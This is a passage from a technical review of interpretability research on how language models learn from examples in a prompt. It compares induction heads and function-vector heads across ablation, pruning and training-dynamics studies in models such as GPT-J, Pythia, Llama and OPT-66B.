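*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports the opposite experiment, which weakened the training signal for induction. The researchers trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one, they left a token out of the loss whenever it and the token before it had already occurred as a pair in the same text. When "the Dursleys" appears a second time, for example, the name stays in the model's input, but predicting it does not count toward the loss. The rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

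After 5,000 of the 19,900 training steps, the ordinary model correctly continued repeated random sequences 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the model with the modified loss. A control that left the same number of randomly chosen tokens out of the loss scored 93.5%, so the difference came from which tokens were left out. By the end of training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads had at some point exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8, compared with one in the modified model. Six of the modified model's ten best prefix matchers lowered the probability of the token they should have copied.

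The researchers then tested both models on 34 tasks that require an answer to be produced rather than copied, such as naming a country's capital. With five examples, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the modified one 19.5%. The average conceals large differences between kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Ordinary model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, such as present to past tense | 30.3% | 39.8% |
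| Translating single words | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Knowledge, such as capitals | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Manipulating letters and lists | 28.6% | 27.3% |
| Classifying or answering questions about sentences | 39.2% | 9.4% |

The modified model did better at grammar and translation, where the right answer almost never appears among the examples. It did far worse at classifying sentences, where a few labels recur and a model can reuse one from the prompt. It also did badly when the answer had to come from the query itself. When asked to pick the first of three items, the ordinary model was right 94.9% of the time and the modified one 19.1%, which is worse than choosing at random.

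This pattern helps explain the strength of Crosbie and Shutova's results. All their tasks involve classification, and the correct label usually appears among the examples, so copying should matter most in tasks like these. Their ablations do not show that a model needs induction heads to translate a word or form a past tense from examples.

When the researchers removed examples that shared the query's answer, the modified model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Part of this gap comes from the sentiment task, which has only two possible labels, so the five remaining examples all had the wrong one. The ordinary model's accuracy on this task fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, but a model is unlikely to produce a label that never appears in its prompt. The grammar and translation results are easier to interpret because they hardly changed when the matching examples were removed.

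In the ordinary model, the token-loss difference rose suddenly early in training, as Olsson and colleagues had found in 2022. In the modified model, it got worse during training, even as the model learned to do tasks from examples. When the researchers measured the difference only on tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model no longer showed the sudden rise, and the two models no longer differed significantly. Most of the rise that Olsson and colleagues attributed to in-context learning in general was probably an improvement in copying.

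These results don't contradict the ablations, because an ordinary model may come to depend on induction heads during training even if different training would have led it to another solution. The modified model also kept some induction, with about a third of the ordinary model's final accuracy at repeating random sequences. A stricter version of the training, which also left out near-repetitions such as the same word with and without a leading space, suppressed copying further. But it excluded more than half of all tokens, and accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, so the effect of losing induction is hard to separate from the effect of excluding so many tokens. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters found similar trends, but that is still far too small to show whether a model the size of OPT-66B could perform well without induction heads.

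## How function-vector heads are found

To continue "hot → cold, big → small, wet →" with "dry", a model must somehow register that the task is to give opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced the internal record of the task to a small number of attention heads. These function-vector heads are the main alternative to induction heads as an explanation of how models perform few-shot tasks.

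### The procedure for one task

Todd and colleagues began with a rough test on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They ran it on many few-shot antonym prompts and averaged the residual stream at the last token in layer 12. When they added this average to the residual stream of a prompt with no examples, GPT-J gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The residual stream at that point evidently contained something about the task, so they looked for the heads that put it there:

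1. They take 100 antonym prompts, each with ten solved examples and a query, that the model completes correctly. For each head, they average its output at the last token.
2. They make 25 new prompts in which they shuffle the answers among the examples, giving pairs such as "hot → small" and "big → cold". The examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. They run the model on a shuffled prompt but replace one head's output at the last token with its average from step 1. The rest of the model runs as usual.
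4. They measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer.

Let $a_h(p)$ be the output of head $h$ at the last token of prompt $p$, and let $P_t$ be the set of correct prompts for task $t$. The average in step 1 is

$$\bar a_h^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_h(p).$$

Let $f(\tilde p)[y]$ be the probability that the model gives to the right answer $y$ on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$. The head's causal indirect effect is the gain from inserting the average:

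$$\text{CIE}_h(\tilde p) = f\bigl(\tilde p \mid a_h := \bar a_h^{\,t}\bigr)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y].$$

Suppose a shuffled prompt ends in "wet" and the model gives "dry" a probability of 0.20. If inserting one head's average raises this to 0.26, the head's indirect effect on that prompt is 0.06.

To find heads that matter for many tasks, Todd and colleagues average this effect over the 25 shuffled prompts of every task. With $T$ tasks, and with $\tilde p_{t,k}$ as the $k$-th shuffled prompt for task $t$, the average indirect effect is

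$$\text{AIE}_h = \frac{1}{25\,T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{k=1}^{25} \text{CIE}_h(\tilde p_{t,k}).$$

The heads with the highest averages form the set $\mathcal{A}$ of function-vector heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of their average outputs on that task:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^{\,t}.$$

The set of heads is the same for every task, but their average outputs differ between tasks, so antonyms and translation have different vectors. To use a vector, Todd and colleagues add it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

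The ranking used only tasks whose answers the model has to supply itself, such as antonyms, and excluded tasks that require picking an item out of the query. It may therefore underrate heads that specialise in copying.

The procedure also takes a lot of compute. Ranking GPT-J's 448 heads on 18 tasks, with 25 shuffled prompts each, requires about 200,000 runs with one head's output replaced. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) proposes a method that takes a single forward pass. It predicts each head's output from the head's average attention between pairs of tokens, then selects the heads whose outputs deviate most from this prediction on few-shot prompts. The resulting vectors trigger tasks about as accurately as those from Todd and colleagues' method.

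### What the vectors can do

Todd and colleagues tested the vectors on six tasks: giving antonyms, capitalising words, naming capital cities, translating English words into French, and forming past tenses and plurals. They added them both to zero-shot prompts, which contained only the query, and to ten-example prompts with shuffled answers. Average accuracy was:

| Model | Heads used | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector | Shuffled | Shuffled with vector |
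|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 10 of 448 | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 50 of 2,816 | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 of 5,120 | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only queries that the model already answers correctly with ten proper examples, so the 83.8% for Llama 2 70B is the share of its few-shot ability that the vector recovers, not its accuracy on all queries. Results for GPT-J were similar without this filter. The vectors also worked on 34 further tasks, where Llama 2 70B reached 74.2% on zero-shot prompts and 93.0% on shuffled ones.

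Accuracy on shuffled prompts is fairly high even without the vector, probably because the wrong answers still show what kind of answer to give. For example, from a list of countries paired with the wrong capitals, a model can still infer that the answer should be a capital.

The number of function-vector heads is partly a choice. In GPT-J, using more than about ten heads improved accuracy little on most tasks. For the larger models, Todd and colleagues increased the number roughly in proportion to the total number of heads, so the 100 heads in Llama 2 70B are not a measured minimum. Even the best single head raised the right answer's probability by an average of only about 0.053 in GPT-J and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B.

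A simple explanation for these results would be that the vector makes certain words more likely, such as the names of capitals. Todd and colleagues give three arguments against this:

- They built an artificial vector that promotes the same 100 words as GPT-J's antonym vector, to the same degree. It gave only 4.8% accuracy on zero-shot antonyms, compared with 48.2% for the real vector. Matching the whole vocabulary gave 39.6%, so promoting words explains part of the effect but not all of it.
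- No fixed shift between word meanings can produce antonyms. If adding $v$ to "hot" gave "cold" and adding $v$ to "cold" gave "hot", then $2v$ would have to be zero.
- The vector has almost no effect when added to late layers (after about layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B). If it promoted the answer directly, it should work there too.

The vector therefore seems to specify the task, while later layers carry it out. That means function-vector heads cannot perform in-context learning alone, even if they turn out to be essential for it.

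These experiments show that the heads' outputs are enough to trigger a task in an otherwise intact model, but only removing the heads could show that the model needs them. Conversely, Quirke (2026) shows in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* that a head can be needed for a task without carrying it from one prompt to another. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing five heads damaged calculations with clock times much more than other problems. Quirke then moved the leading head's output from a time-addition prompt to a time-subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.209. But an output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the head was not transferring addition specifically. In Quirke's setup, known function vectors did transfer into prompts that left the task open.

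### The check against induction

The ten function-vector heads in GPT-J attend mainly to the answers in the examples, such as "cold" and "small". Induction heads should do much the same on these prompts. Each answer follows the marker "A:", and the prompt ends with "A:", so a head that attends to whatever followed the marker earlier will attend to the answers.

Todd and colleagues therefore also measured prefix matching on repeated random tokens. Three of the ten heads scored 0.49, 0.56 and 0.31, all above the threshold of 0.3 that some researchers use for induction heads. Other function-vector heads attended to the answers in few-shot prompts but did not show the induction pattern on random tokens, and some heads with high prefix-matching scores had little indirect effect.

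Todd and colleagues conclude that induction heads, along with others, contribute to function vectors. An overlap of three in ten is far more than chance would produce if only a few per cent of GPT-J's heads pass that threshold, but it comes from one fairly small model. Yin and Steinhardt later compared induction heads and function-vector heads in twelve models.

### Heads that suppress the right answer

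A head's indirect effect is negative if inserting its average output makes the right answer less likely. Such a head ranks low and is left out of the function vector. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied heads that work against the right answer in three Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters.

Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers labelled "A" or "B" according to a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is greater than 7", followed by a final pair to label. One family of rules compared the numbers or their sum with a threshold or with each other. The other depended on whether their sum was divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Wang first looked for heads whose contribution to the right label depended on the labels in the examples. He then changed the rule while keeping the final pair the same, and measured whether each head moved the model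 towards the right label or away from it. Across the six combinations of model and rule family, he counted 54 cases of a head supporting the right label (a "writer") and 27 of a head suppressing it (a "canceller").

On 500 new prompts per combination, zeroing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, while zeroing the supporting heads lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4 points. The two groups' effects can also cancel out. In the smallest model, on the first family of rules, removing the supporting heads reduced the right label's log-probability advantage over the wrong one by 0.25 nats, removing the suppressing heads increased it by 0.29 nats, and removing both groups barely changed it.

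The intact models chose between two labels and were right only 54.6 to 60.8% of the time, so the accuracy gains are less impressive than they look. If the number pairs and rules were evenly distributed, always giving the more common label would score about 61% on the first family and 71% on the second. Some of the gain could therefore come from a general shift towards that label. Under mean ablation, accuracy changed by between -0.2 and +7.4 points.

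Whether a head suppresses the right answer also depends on the task. When Wang removed the suppressing heads found with the first family of rules and tested the model on antonyms, the right answer's logit fell by 1.56, so those heads were helping on that task. The title of his paper goes further than its evidence, because he did not select any of the heads by Todd and colleagues' score and acknowledges that the overlap between the two selections is unknown.

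Other researchers have also found heads that make the right answer less likely. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) reports that, when a model made errors in multi-step reasoning, disabling the ten heads with the lowest indirect effects raised the probability of the correct token the most. Induction heads can also reduce accuracy. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tested a task whose right answer combines known parts in a way the prompt has not shown. Disrupting the 16 strongest induction heads in Pythia-2.8B raised accuracy on the next part of the answer from 18 to 49% when the preceding tokens were correct. When the model had to write the whole answer itself, accuracy rose only from 5 to 11%.

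### Why pruning may keep suppressing heads

The importance score that Bansal and colleagues used for OPT-66B does not distinguish heads that help from heads that harm, so some of the 1,382 heads that remain after pruning 70% may strongly suppress the right answer.

Wang tested a similar ranking, ordering heads by the size of their effect under mean ablation, regardless of direction. On the first family of rules, the top 20 heads in each model included 9 of the 14 suppressing heads but only 1 of the 27 supporting ones. On the second family, they included 16 of 27 supporting heads and 1 of 13 suppressing ones. Ranking by size can thus select more suppressing than supporting heads on one task and more supporting than suppressing heads on another.

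In OPT-66B, the score also takes the absolute value separately for each prompt, before averaging. Consider a head whose removal would raise the loss by 0.05 on half the prompts and lower it by 0.05 on the other half:

$$\tfrac12\,|0.05| + \tfrac12\,|-0.05| = 0.05, \qquad \tfrac12\,(0.05) + \tfrac12\,(-0.05) = 0.$$

The importance score would be 0.05, the same as for a head that helps on every prompt, even though removing this head would leave the average loss unchanged. A signed average would give it zero, but would also hide heads with large effects in both directions. Todd and colleagues' score has this weakness. A head that is essential for antonyms but harmful for translation could miss the top group because its effects cancel out.

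This difference limits what comparing the two rankings can show. Even if every function-vector head in OPT-66B survived pruning, many other surviving heads could have a large importance score and a negative indirect effect. Adler and colleagues' method shares the importance score's limitation because it ranks heads by the size of their deviation, not by whether they help.

### Dependence on the format of the prompt

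If function vectors encode a task in general, the vector for antonyms should be similar however a prompt presents the task. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J's vectors on 20 other prompt layouts, with different markers around the examples. Average accuracy was 40.0% on zero-shot prompts and 76.2% on shuffled ones, below the 57.5% and 90.8% with the original layout. In all these layouts, the model still had to write out the answer.

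Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested larger changes in format. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion, two of which are larger than OPT-66B. They presented seven tasks, including antonyms and past tenses, as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions involving another language, and multiple-choice questions in English.

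For the same task, the function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity near 0). In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, although most of the pairs came from different tasks. The vectors therefore reflected the format more than the task.

In one of their examples, a prompt gave Llama 3.1 70B three examples of antonyms, then two of English–French translation, and ended with "salty". The model favoured the start of the French translation. Adding an antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. Adding one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in those prompts began with a bracket.

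Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same task, regardless of format. In the two largest models, at most one of the top 20 heads by this measure was also in the top 20 by indirect effect. The vectors from these "concept" heads gave "sweet" in all three formats, but had little effect on prompts with no examples. They seem to strengthen a task already in the prompt, whereas function vectors can introduce one.

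Different vectors need not come from different heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, Opiełka and colleagues took average outputs from one format and inserted them into shuffled prompts in another. They then compared the five heads with the largest effects with the five best function-vector heads:

| From | Into | Largest effect of a head | Shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | French, open-ended | 0.22 | 4 of 5 |
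| French, open-ended | English, open-ended | 0.41 | 4 of 5 |
| Multiple-choice | English, open-ended | 0.23 | 3 of 5 |
| Multiple-choice | French, open-ended | 0.12 | 4 of 5 |
| English, open-ended | Multiple-choice | 0.02 | 2 of 5 |
| French, open-ended | Multiple-choice | 0.01 | 1 of 5 |

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the same heads drive the task in every format. The evidence is good for open-ended prompts, but the effects for multiple-choice prompts are too small to rank the heads reliably. It is also somewhat puzzling that outputs from multiple-choice prompts help with open-ended ones if the two formats' vectors are nearly orthogonal. The vectors may share a small component that has a disproportionately large effect.

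The task format could affect comparisons with the heads that survived pruning in OPT-66B, because most of Bansal and colleagues' tasks involved choosing between given options. Function-vector heads identified on open-ended word tasks may not be the ones that matter most for such choices.

### How examples add up within one prompt

Todd and colleagues' vectors are averages over many prompts, but a model has to work out the task from a single prompt. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this in six models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They identified 20 to 70 function-vector heads in each model with the usual procedure, then summed those heads' outputs on one prompt to get a vector for that prompt.

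To isolate the contribution of example $i$, they let the last token attend only to that example and the query, and recorded the resulting vector $v_i$. They then tested whether the full vector is a weighted sum of these parts:

$$v(p) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i.$$

The weight $w_i$ depends on the example's position but is the same for all prompts in a batch. In Gemma 2 2B, the reconstructed vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones. They also recovered most of the real vectors' ability to trigger the task on zero-shot prompts. The fit could have been worse, because a head's attention to one example can change when the others are present.

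On ordinary tasks, function-vector heads generally attend more to later examples. When some examples are ambiguous, they attend more to the clear ones. For instance, "let → let" could illustrate either the past tense or plain repetition, while "make → made" rules out repetition. In one test by Wang and colleagues with ten examples, the three unambiguous ones received 61% of the heads' attention to the examples. Their share was only 32% when the researchers blocked attention between the examples.

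Wang and colleagues then separated the effect of this redirected attention from the effect of changes in the values the heads read. The change in attention improved the vectors more consistently. Function-vector heads therefore depend on earlier heads that pass information between examples. Todd and colleagues' procedure cannot identify heads that only pass information between examples, because it replaces outputs only at the last token. Pruning could still keep these heads, since the importance score depends on their effect on the answer through later layers.

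## Induction heads and function-vector heads compared

Todd and colleagues found that three of the ten function-vector heads in GPT-J also behave like induction heads. If such heads are common, researchers who remove induction heads also unknowingly remove function-vector heads, and may attribute the effects of function vectors to induction. Yin and Steinhardt designed their study to separate the two kinds of heads.

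### Few shared heads, but correlated scores

Yin and Steinhardt examined 12 models: seven from the Pythia family (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), four versions of GPT-2 (117 million to 1.6 billion) and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head a prefix-matching score and a function-vector score, which is Todd and colleagues' average indirect effect. They counted the top 2% of heads by prefix-matching score as induction heads and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads.

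In seven models, no head was in both groups. In the other five, 5 to 15% of the induction heads were also function-vector heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, such as Llama 2 7B, the top 2% that makes up each group is about 20 heads, so 5% is one shared head and 15% is three. Two random sets of 20 would share at least one head about a third of the time. The smallest Pythia model has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head and an overlap would be hard to detect.

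The full rankings are more closely related. In most of the models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for prefix matching, and induction heads were at around the same percentile for function-vector score. Random heads would average the 50th. In a model with 1,024 heads, about 50 heads rank above one at the 95th percentile, so that head misses the top 20 even though it matches prefixes better than nearly all the others.

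This correlation complicates any ablation, because removing the top 10% of heads by prefix matching probably removes many of the function-vector heads too.

### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt's solution was to exclude the top heads of one kind when removing the other. To remove $n$ induction heads, they chose the $n$ heads with the highest prefix-matching scores that were not in the top 2% by function-vector score. They likewise excluded the top 2% by prefix-matching score when removing function-vector heads.

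The following toy model has eight heads, and the top two of each kind are protected:

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Function-vector score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| G | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| H | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Without exclusion, the experimenter removes induction heads A, B and C. But B is also the second-best function-vector head, so a drop in accuracy could come from the loss of either function. With exclusion, the experimenter protects B and E and removes A, C and D. In the reverse experiment, the experimenter protects A and B and removes E, F and D.

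Head D is removed both times because it ranks fourth on both scores and neither rule protects it. The method therefore separates the two kinds of head only at the top of the rankings. Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of heads. At 20%, they removed about 200 heads from a model with 1,024 but protected only about 20, so the two sets of removed heads may still have shared many heads.

Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks. Eleven came from Todd and colleagues' collection and were kept separate from the 26 tasks used to compute function-vector scores. Of the other eight, four were variations on existing tasks and four tested whether a model can track which property belongs to which thing.

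When heads belonging to both groups were not excluded, removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still did more harm than removing random ones. The two effects became more similar as more heads were removed, which one would expect if the two sets increasingly overlapped.

In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that most of the apparent contribution of induction heads came from those that also score high as function-vector heads. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

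The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect, because their score measures an effect on the right answer in few-shot prompts, which is close to what the ablation tests. The prefix-matching score for induction heads measures only attention on random tokens. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing prevents the selection from being tailored to particular tasks, but most tasks in both groups are short exercises of the same kind. A fairer test would also choose induction heads by a causal measure, such as the one Feucht and colleagues developed for copying.

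The result also does not prove that few-shot learning works without induction, because the protected function-vector heads may perform some induction themselves, though most are probably weak at it. In Llama-3-8B, for example, a head at the 90th to 95th percentile for prefix matching scores less than 0.3.

### Why token-loss difference gives another answer

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablation with exclusion on 10,000 ordinary texts and measured the token-loss difference. On this measure, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads. The choice of measure therefore largely explains why Olsson and colleagues emphasised induction heads and Yin and Steinhardt did not.

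A later experiment suggests why the measures disagree. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) removed 9% of the heads from an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, again with exclusion, and measured how much the loss increased at each position in a text. When they removed function-vector heads, the increase was similar at most positions after the first few, but when they removed induction heads, it was larger at later positions.

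The token-loss difference does not reflect damage that is the same at early and late positions. Suppose, hypothetically, that removing function-vector heads adds 0.30 nats to the loss at both token 50 and token 500, while removing induction heads adds 0.05 at token 50 and 0.15 at token 500. The token-loss difference stays the same in the first case and falls by 0.10 in the second, even though the first ablation did more damage at both positions. In Kapl and colleagues' ordinary model, removing function-vector heads did hurt prediction more than removing induction heads, even late in the text. A small change in the token-loss difference is therefore poor evidence that function-vector heads are unimportant for ordinary text.

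### How heads change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads of the seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens), and function-vector heads at around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). The date for induction heads is close to the period in which Olsson and colleagues saw them form. Both dates are approximate because there were only eight snapshots per model.

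Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Early in training, they matched prefixes about as well as the heads that later specialised in induction. Their prefix-matching scores then declined while their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no change in the opposite direction, as the heads that ended up as the best prefix matchers had low function-vector scores throughout training.

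Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared, long before step 16,000, and kept improving until the end of training. Function-vector heads can't explain the early improvement if they had not yet formed. Induction heads may have been enough for the easier tasks at that stage, or function vectors may already have existed in a form too weak for the score to detect.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about how induction heads and function-vector heads are related. One is that induction heads are a "stepping stone" towards function-vector heads. On this view, a model first learns the simple induction mechanism, then replaces it in some heads with a more effective one. This would explain why induction heads turn into function-vector heads but not the reverse, and why the remaining induction heads matter little for few-shot accuracy. It does not explain the function-vector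 heads that never had high prefix-matching scores.

The other conjecture is that function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. Their prefix-matching scores would then fall because their attention serves several purposes, even though they still perform induction. This would explain the correlation between the scores. But it also implies that function-vector heads that do little induction should be less important, and removing those heads still seriously hurt performance.

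Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing the stepping-stone idea by suppressing induction heads during training. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports a similar experiment. Its 1-billion-parameter model, whose training gave little incentive to learn copying, still developed function-vector heads that were causally important for tasks whose answers the model could not copy. When the researchers excluded examples that shared the query's answer, this model began to learn such tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model. Strong induction heads therefore do not seem to be a necessary stage, but weak ones might be, since the training did not eliminate prefix matching completely.

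The same researchers found that some heads may lean towards induction from the start. They gave a model with random weights the layer 4 output of a partly trained copy, which contains information about each position's previous token. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the three heads with the highest scores were also among the five best prefix matchers at the end of training. If heads with this tendency are also more likely to become function-vector heads, the two scores could be correlated without one mechanism developing from the other. The experiment did not test that possibility.

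Some evidence also supports a combined mechanism. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines off-by-one addition, in which the examples in the prompt give sums that are one too high, such as "1 + 1 = 3". It identifies a circuit that resembles induction but carries a function instead of a token. Certain heads write "add one" into the residual stream at the equals sign, and each supplies a different part of the function. Tests on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B gave signs of the same mechanism. This shows that an induction-like circuit can carry a task, but one arithmetic task isn't enough to establish that function-vector heads usually work this way.

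### Models that copy or reuse their layers

Kapl and colleagues mainly wanted to compare ordinary models with two unusual designs. A depth-grown model starts with a few layers and repeatedly duplicates some of them during training, and the copies then develop separately. A looped model applies the same block of layers more than once each time it processes a text.

The largest comparison used three models, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The ordinary model had 36 layers throughout training. The depth-grown model started with four layers and ended with 36. The looped model had 28 different layers but applied eight of them twice, so it also had 36 steps of computation.

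Kapl and colleagues used ablation with exclusion and 19 few-shot tasks, following Yin and Steinhardt. In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads had a larger effect on the token-loss difference. This replicated Yin and Steinhardt's main result in newly trained models.

When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, the depth-grown and looped models lost more few-shot performance than the ordinary model. At 9% removal, induction heads also became more important than function-vector heads for predicting late tokens in the depth-grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary one.

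Duplication helps to explain this in the depth-grown model. Its 12 best prefix matchers descended from four heads in the original four-layer model, and ten of them came from two heads that were already strong induction heads before the first duplication. The finished model's top prefix-matching scores were higher than the ordinary model's, and its function-vector scores were lower.

The looped model's greater reliance on induction heads is harder to explain, because its best prefix matchers scored about the same as the ordinary model's and its function-vector scores were slightly higher. Scores alone evidently do not determine how much a model depends on each kind of head. Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each type at each size, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

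These results matter for OPT-66B because they show that size alone does not determine a model's balance between induction heads and function-vector heads. Models with the same number of processing steps and the same training data can differ in how much they use induction.

### Recognising a task and learning it

Few-shot accuracy depends on task recognition, which is knowing which answers are possible (for example, "positive" and "negative"), and task learning, which is working out from the examples which answer goes with which input. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for the heads behind each ability in six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They used seven classification datasets, with eight examples in each prompt.

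Every label $y$ has a vector $u_y$, and the dot product of this vector with the model's final residual stream gives the label's logit (leaving aside a normalisation step). Let $a_h$ be a head's output at the last token, and let $P$ be the projection onto the space spanned by the label vectors, which keeps only the part of the output that concerns the labels. If $y$ is the correct label, the two scores are

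$$\text{recognition}_h = \lVert P a_h \rVert, \qquad \text{learning}_h = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y}\; a_h \cdot (u_y - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a_h \rVert}.$$

Suppose the vector for "positive" is $(1, 0, 0)$, the vector for "negative" is $(0, 1, 0)$, and "positive" is correct. A head with output $(3, 3, 1)$ has a recognition score of $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$ and a learning score of 0, because it promotes both labels equally. A head with output $(1, -1, 2)$ has a recognition score of 1.4, but its learning score is $2/1.4 \approx 1.4$, because it promotes the correct label and suppresses the other.

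Yang and colleagues then removed the top 3% of each kind of head from Llama-3-8B. Removing the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the learning heads reduced accuracy by about 30%, but reduced the share of valid labels by only about 10%. The recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, whereas the learning heads varied widely.

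Induction heads resembled the recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, at about the top 20% for recognition but only the top 50% for learning. Removing them had much the same effect as removing recognition heads. Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads mainly help a model recognise the set of labels rather than choose the right one.

They also connect this result to function vectors. When they added the summed outputs of the recognition heads to prompts without examples, accuracy on the classification tasks returned to about its level with examples. The learning heads' outputs worked better for writing film reviews with a given sentiment. In the two Qwen models, the learning heads' outputs also worked as well as the recognition heads' on classification, so the roles of the two types of head are less distinct in those models.

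The link between induction and recognition depends on an unusual definition of an induction head. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly each head attends from the final colon of a few-shot prompt to the labels in the examples, instead of using repeated random tokens. Function-vector heads attend to those labels too, so many of the "induction heads" in this study may be function-vector heads. Yang and colleagues also cite Yin and Steinhardt as having found a strong overlap between the two kinds, but Yin and Steinhardt found almost none among the top-ranked heads.

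Crosbie and Shutova's results don't fit the conclusion well either. Their scoring ignored invalid answers, yet removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores still lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy to near chance on some tasks. The removed heads must therefore have helped the model choose between labels, whether by induction or some other function.

### Rereading Crosbie and Shutova's ablations

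Crosbie and Shutova, like Yin and Steinhardt, found that removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores hurts accuracy more than removing random heads. Crosbie and Shutova concluded that induction heads are essential for matching patterns in few-shot prompts, which seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. The two studies explain the accuracy loss differently because only Yin and Steinhardt checked which of the removed heads also had high function-vector scores.

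Crosbie and Shutova's attention-knockout experiment does not settle the question, because it blocked attention to the labels in the examples, which function-vector heads may also need. In Pythia models, Wang found that the task-sensitive heads supporting the right answer directed 34 to 52% of their attention to such labels. If a head performs both functions, the knockout would therefore disable both without showing which one mattered.

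The tasks may also explain part of the disagreement. Copying helps most on classification tasks like Crosbie and Shutova's, but Yin and Steinhardt's 19 tasks include many whose answers the model has to produce itself, such as translating English words into German. Induction could be important for some tasks and still contribute little to the average over all 19. Repeating Crosbie and Shutova's experiment with exclusion would help distinguish these explanations, especially in InternLM2-20B, which is almost three times the size of the largest model Yin and Steinhardt tested.

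### Another explanation for the overlap in OPT-66B

Yin and Steinhardt list Bansal and colleagues among the researchers who found that removing induction heads reduces few-shot accuracy. That is not quite right, because Bansal and colleagues removed the heads with the lowest importance scores, not the induction heads. But confusion between induction heads and function-vector heads could still affect the overlap they reported between pruning-resistant heads and induction heads.

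The importance score estimates how much a head affects the correct answer, so function-vector heads should tend to score well and survive pruning. If they also match prefixes better than most heads, as they do in the smaller models, keeping them would raise the retained prefix-matching capacity. The surviving heads would then look somewhat like induction heads, even if the model did not use induction for the tasks. Bansal and colleagues could not check this in 2022 because Todd and colleagues did not publish their method for finding function-vector heads until 2023.

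A rough calculation with invented scores suggests that the top 2% of function-vector heads could not produce a large overlap by themselves. Suppose OPT-66B has 92 function-vector heads (2% of the total) with an average prefix-matching score of 0.1, another 92 induction heads with an average of 0.5, and 4,424 other heads with an average of 0.02. If all the function-vector heads survive and the other 1,290 survivors are chosen at random, the survivors hold 33% of the prefix-matching capacity, compared with 30% by chance. If the function-vector heads average 0.25 instead, the figure is 39%. For a large overlap, the correlation would have to extend well down the rankings, or many true induction heads would have to survive as well.

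The findings also may not apply to OPT-66B, which has about nine times as many parameters as the largest model Yin and Steinhardt tested. The difference between the two kinds of head grew with model size, which favours the new explanation if the trend continues, but only two of their models had close to 7 billion parameters.

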